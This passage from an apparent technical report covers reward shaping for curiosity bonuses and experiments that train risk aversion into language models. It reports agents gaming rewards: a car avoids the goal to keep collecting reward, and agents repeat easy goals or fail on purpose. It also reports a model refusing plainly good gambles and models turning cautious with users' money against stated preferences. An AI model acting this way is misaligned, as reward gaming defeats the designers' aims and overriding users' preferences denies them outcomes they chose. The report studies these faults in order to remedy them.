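Each middle score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the sum is γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀. If the final score is zero, only −Φ₀ remains, and nothing the agent does after the start can change it.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the starting state scores 2, and two paths lead to the end. One follows a ledge through states that score 5 and 4, and the other follows a corridor through states that score 1 and 3.

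| Path | Bonus at step 1 | Bonus at step 2 | Bonus at step 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 2.5 | −1.4 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| Corridor | −1.1 | 1.7 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

The bonus draws the agent towards the ledge at first, but its later values cancel that advantage. The bonus for a gamble also totals −2 whatever the outcome, so it doesn't change the agent's best choice between a gamble and a sure thing. This holds only if the final state has a score of zero. If the ledge ended in a state with a score of 5, that path would gain an extra 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.6, which might lead the agent to choose it.

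### Cancelling a curiosity bonus

A novelty bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, so a fixed score for each state cannot reproduce it. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, instead give the bonus as usual until the last step of an episode, then subtract it all. To cancel the bonuses after discounting, the deduction has to be larger than their sum. If the agent receives bonuses of 0.2 and 0.1 on the first two of three steps and γ is 0.9, the last step deducts 0.2/0.81 + 0.1/0.9, or about 0.36. Discounted to the start, that is 0.29, the same as the discounted total of the two bonuses.

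The best policy provably stays the same as long as the bonus at each step does not depend on the agent's future actions. Prediction error and random network distillation (RND) meet this condition. Empowerment generally does not, because it measures what the agent could do next.

The deduction can be large in a long episode. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, a bonus of 0.1 on the first step leads to a deduction of about 15 on the last step. An agent that has not yet learned where the deduction comes from may learn to treat the places it reaches late in an episode as bad, which discourages it from exploring them. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus from each bonus, so that the adjusted bonuses and the final deduction both average about zero.

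Both versions were tested in a small grid where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. At the largest bonus tested, the agent took 62 steps on average with an ordinary novelty bonus and 51 with the corrected version, which subtracts the average. With the uncorrected version it took 635, so it hardly ever reached the goal, and an agent with no bonus did no better. In a second grid, with a cliff to avoid, RND distracted the agent from the goal, while the corrected version did as well as no bonus. Both grids are tiny, and no agent learned a stable policy in a longer cliff world.

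The method would not help with every bonus. In *CDE*, a language model receives its surprise bonus once, for the finished answer. Conversion leaves the last step with no bonus of its own, so this bonus would disappear. Fading the bonus is the more natural remedy in this case.

### Scoring what the agent knows

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to taking back the whole bonus at the end of an episode, because what the agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next. Their bonus is again γ times the new score minus the old one, but the score φ depends on the agent's whole history and carries over between episodes.

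The score at the end of an episode is no longer zero, so the bonus could still favour one policy over another. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if the score never falls and has an upper limit, this advantage eventually becomes as small as the designer likes. Such a score can rise only so far, so the rises left to earn eventually become negligible during training.

In one test, an agent chose among 100 levers, one of which gave a reward. The score was the number of different levers it had tried, and the discount factor γ was 0.9. Pulling a new lever earned 0.9 more than pulling an old one, but it also lowered every later bonus by 0.1. Once discounted, those losses add up to 0.9, which cancels the gain. The agent tried more levers with this bonus than without one, and it still settled on the right lever. A bonus for varied choices made it alternate between the right lever and others.

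The same idea can fix other rewards in this report. Scoring the agent's best competence so far would give it nothing for forgetting a skill and relearning it, unlike a reward for absolute learning progress. For curiosity, Lidayan and colleagues suggest scoring the best accuracy so far of the agent's model on a fixed set of examples. The agent cannot keep raising that score by watching static. In a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, a reward for distance from the bottom taught the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Scoring a slightly smoothed version of its greatest distance so far helped it reach the goal sooner.

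In meta-learning, where training produces a learning algorithm, the score can rise and fall freely without changing which algorithm is best. Lidayan and colleagues tested this with two slot machines, one that paid out 10% of the time and one that paid out 90%, and gave the learner ten plays. A plain reward for playing whichever machine won first produced a learner that stayed too long with machines that had won early by luck. The potential-based version sped up training and still led to the best strategy.

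### What the guarantees leave out

**These proofs concern the policy that maximises the reward, which a real agent may never reach.** In the key-and-door grid, both versions of the cancelled bonus have the same guarantee, but the agent solved the task with one and failed with the other. Lidayan and colleagues' result holds only after some unspecified point in training. If a designer stops training once the score levels off, the agent may still act as if the bonus were worth chasing.

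The proofs also don't restrict what the agent does while it is learning. The bonus is supposed to draw the agent towards unfamiliar places early on, and some of those places may be next to lava. In a simulation this wastes only computing time, but an agent that learns by spending real money or moving a real robot can do lasting damage before the terms cancel.

Cancelling a bonus restores the attitude that the task's own reward implies, which is to be risk-neutral about that reward. It cannot make an agent cautious, so a designer who wants a risk-averse agent has to train it to be one.

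### Training caution at low stakes

Developers can safely offer a model small gambles in training, but Thornley and MacAskill's proposal depends on what the model would do with an enormous one. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested how far caution learned on small gambles carries over to larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, aiming for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). They then offered it choices between a likely modest payoff and a less likely astronomical one, with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than in training.

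| Method | Cautious choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Steering the model's internal activity | 39% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Training on worked examples | 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | 70% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models but consider the caution too inconsistent to serve as a safeguard. If a model chose cautiously 70% of the time and each choice were independent, it would make ten cautious choices in a row about 3% of the time.

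A model can also score highly at these stakes without having learned the right degree of caution. In one test question, the options carried a 14% and a 22% chance of losing $70,000, with possible gains of $28,000 and $890,000. With a = 0.01 per dollar, the possible loss makes the gains irrelevant, so a model could find the right answer just by comparing 14% with 22%. Tests in which the gamble is the right choice are therefore just as important.

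### Teaching a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues taught the attitude through a written description of a character, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the CARA formula. They wrote twelve versions of the description, which they call a constitution. During training, the model responded to 960 everyday dilemmas without seeing the constitution, while a frozen copy had the constitution in its prompt. Training moved the model's word choices towards the copy's. None of the dilemmas was a menu of numerical gambles like those in the main test.

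The table gives results for the best constitution on each of four models. The first three columns of figures show how often the model made the CARA choice on menus of gambles. The fourth averages four tests that changed the format, for example by giving the odds in words instead of numbers. The last shows how often the model accepted gambles that were slightly better than the alternative.

| Model | Before training | With the constitution in the prompt | After training | Changed formats | Accepted good gambles |
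|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 85% | 54% | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 86% | 39% | 95% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 87% | 86% | 77% | 59% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 88% | 91% | 75% | 0% |

On the menus, the Gemma models seem to have learned much more of the character than the Qwen models, but the last two columns reverse that ranking. Gemma-4-31B turned down all the good gambles, though it had accepted them all before training. When asked how much of a budget to put into a gamble, it answered in about two tokens and always chose too little. The Qwen models wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning and usually chose close to the right amount. Gemma-4-31B appears to have learned to refuse gambles in these formats, but not to calculate when it should accept them.

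The wording of the constitution also mattered. On Gemma-4-31B, statements about what the model is like produced the CARA choice on 80% of menus on average, compared with 57% for instructions about what to do in particular situations. Training the same model on worked examples with ties produced the CARA choice on 89% of menus, nearly as many as the best constitution. On a separate set of menus that tests for excessive caution, the tie-trained model chose correctly 98.5% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the best constitution.

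The training also changed the model's choices about a user's money, although the constitution says to follow the user's own preferences there. Gemma-4-12B made the CARA choice with a user's money 23% of the time before training and 46% afterwards, averaged over the twelve constitutions. Dhoot and colleagues count this as successful transfer, but it would be a fault for a user who wants to maximise average returns.

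All four models also became more likely to say they prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. As a control, Dhoot and colleagues trained each model on the character of someone who looks after a small-town mineral collection.

| Model | Prefers the earlier reward, before training | After caution training (average) | After mineral-collection training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% |
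| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% |

About half of the rise in the Qwen models also occurred with the mineral collection, so that half may come from this kind of training in general. In the Gemma models, most or all of the rise seems to come from the caution. These are questionnaire answers, which may not match what the models do. If they do match, a model would have less interest in future wages. At a discount rate of 100% a year, the 10 cents a day in Thornley and MacAskill's example would become about $1. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed.

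**These experiments show that training can shape a model's attitude to risk, but they don't show that a curiosity or achievement bonus can.** Zhang and colleagues trained models on gambles, Dhoot and colleagues trained them on a description of caution, and Ouyang and colleagues made them more cautious through alignment tuning. None of the three teams rewarded a model for novelty, progress or success at hard tasks.

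### An adjustable attitude

A developer whose users want different amounts of caution could train one model with an adjustable caution setting. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for caution about bad answers. Its training objective is the average score of the worst fraction q of a model's answers. With ten answers, this is the average of the two lowest scores when q = 0.2 and of all ten when q = 1. An earlier method, in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), fixes q before training. Liu and colleagues instead vary q during training and give it to the model as an input that changes a small part of the model's parameters.

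One experiment used a very small model, with 70 million parameters, on prompts that can lead to harmful answers. At q = 0.2, a setting not used in training, the adjustable model scored 8.54, almost the same as a model trained for exactly that setting (8.58). An untrained model that only had the setting in its prompt scored 0.98.

Making the model adjustable added little on this task. A model trained only at the most cautious setting scored within 0.06 points of the adjustable one at every setting the training had skipped. The gap was larger when the task was to write positive film reviews. At q = 0.8, the permanently cautious model scored 0.79 and the adjustable one 0.90, although scores varied by 0.2 or more between runs. Liu and colleagues did not test the models on gambles over money, so we don't yet know whether a setting like this could match a user's financial caution.

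### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Different causes can produce the same behaviour, so the designer should confirm the cause before choosing a remedy, ideally by training the same agent without the bonus.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps watching coin tosses or static | A prediction-error bonus that never fades | Use a bonus that ignores noise |
| It gives up points for gambles that are new to it | A novelty bonus with too much weight | Lower the weight, or fade it to zero |
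| It still gives up points late in training | A bonus that changes the best policy | Use a potential-based version, or finish training without the bonus |
| It avoids anything that might end the episode | A steady bonus that stops when the episode ends | Let the bonus part of the return continue into the next episode |
| It forgets and relearns the same skill | A reward for absolute learning progress | Score its best competence so far |
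| It repeats an easy goal, or fails on purpose | An achievement reward that it can earn repeatedly | Reward each goal once |
| It avoids a variable option even with no bonus | Bad luck in its first few tries | Make it try the option more often |
| It is cautious with small sums and bold with large ones | Caution that did not carry over to larger stakes | Train on more varied gambles, and keep some larger stakes for testing |
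| It turns down plainly good gambles | Training that rewarded refusal more than calculation | Add ties and good gambles to the training, and let the model reason before it answers |
| It is cautious with a user's money against the user's wishes | Caution that spread from its own resources | Train and test it on users with different preferences |
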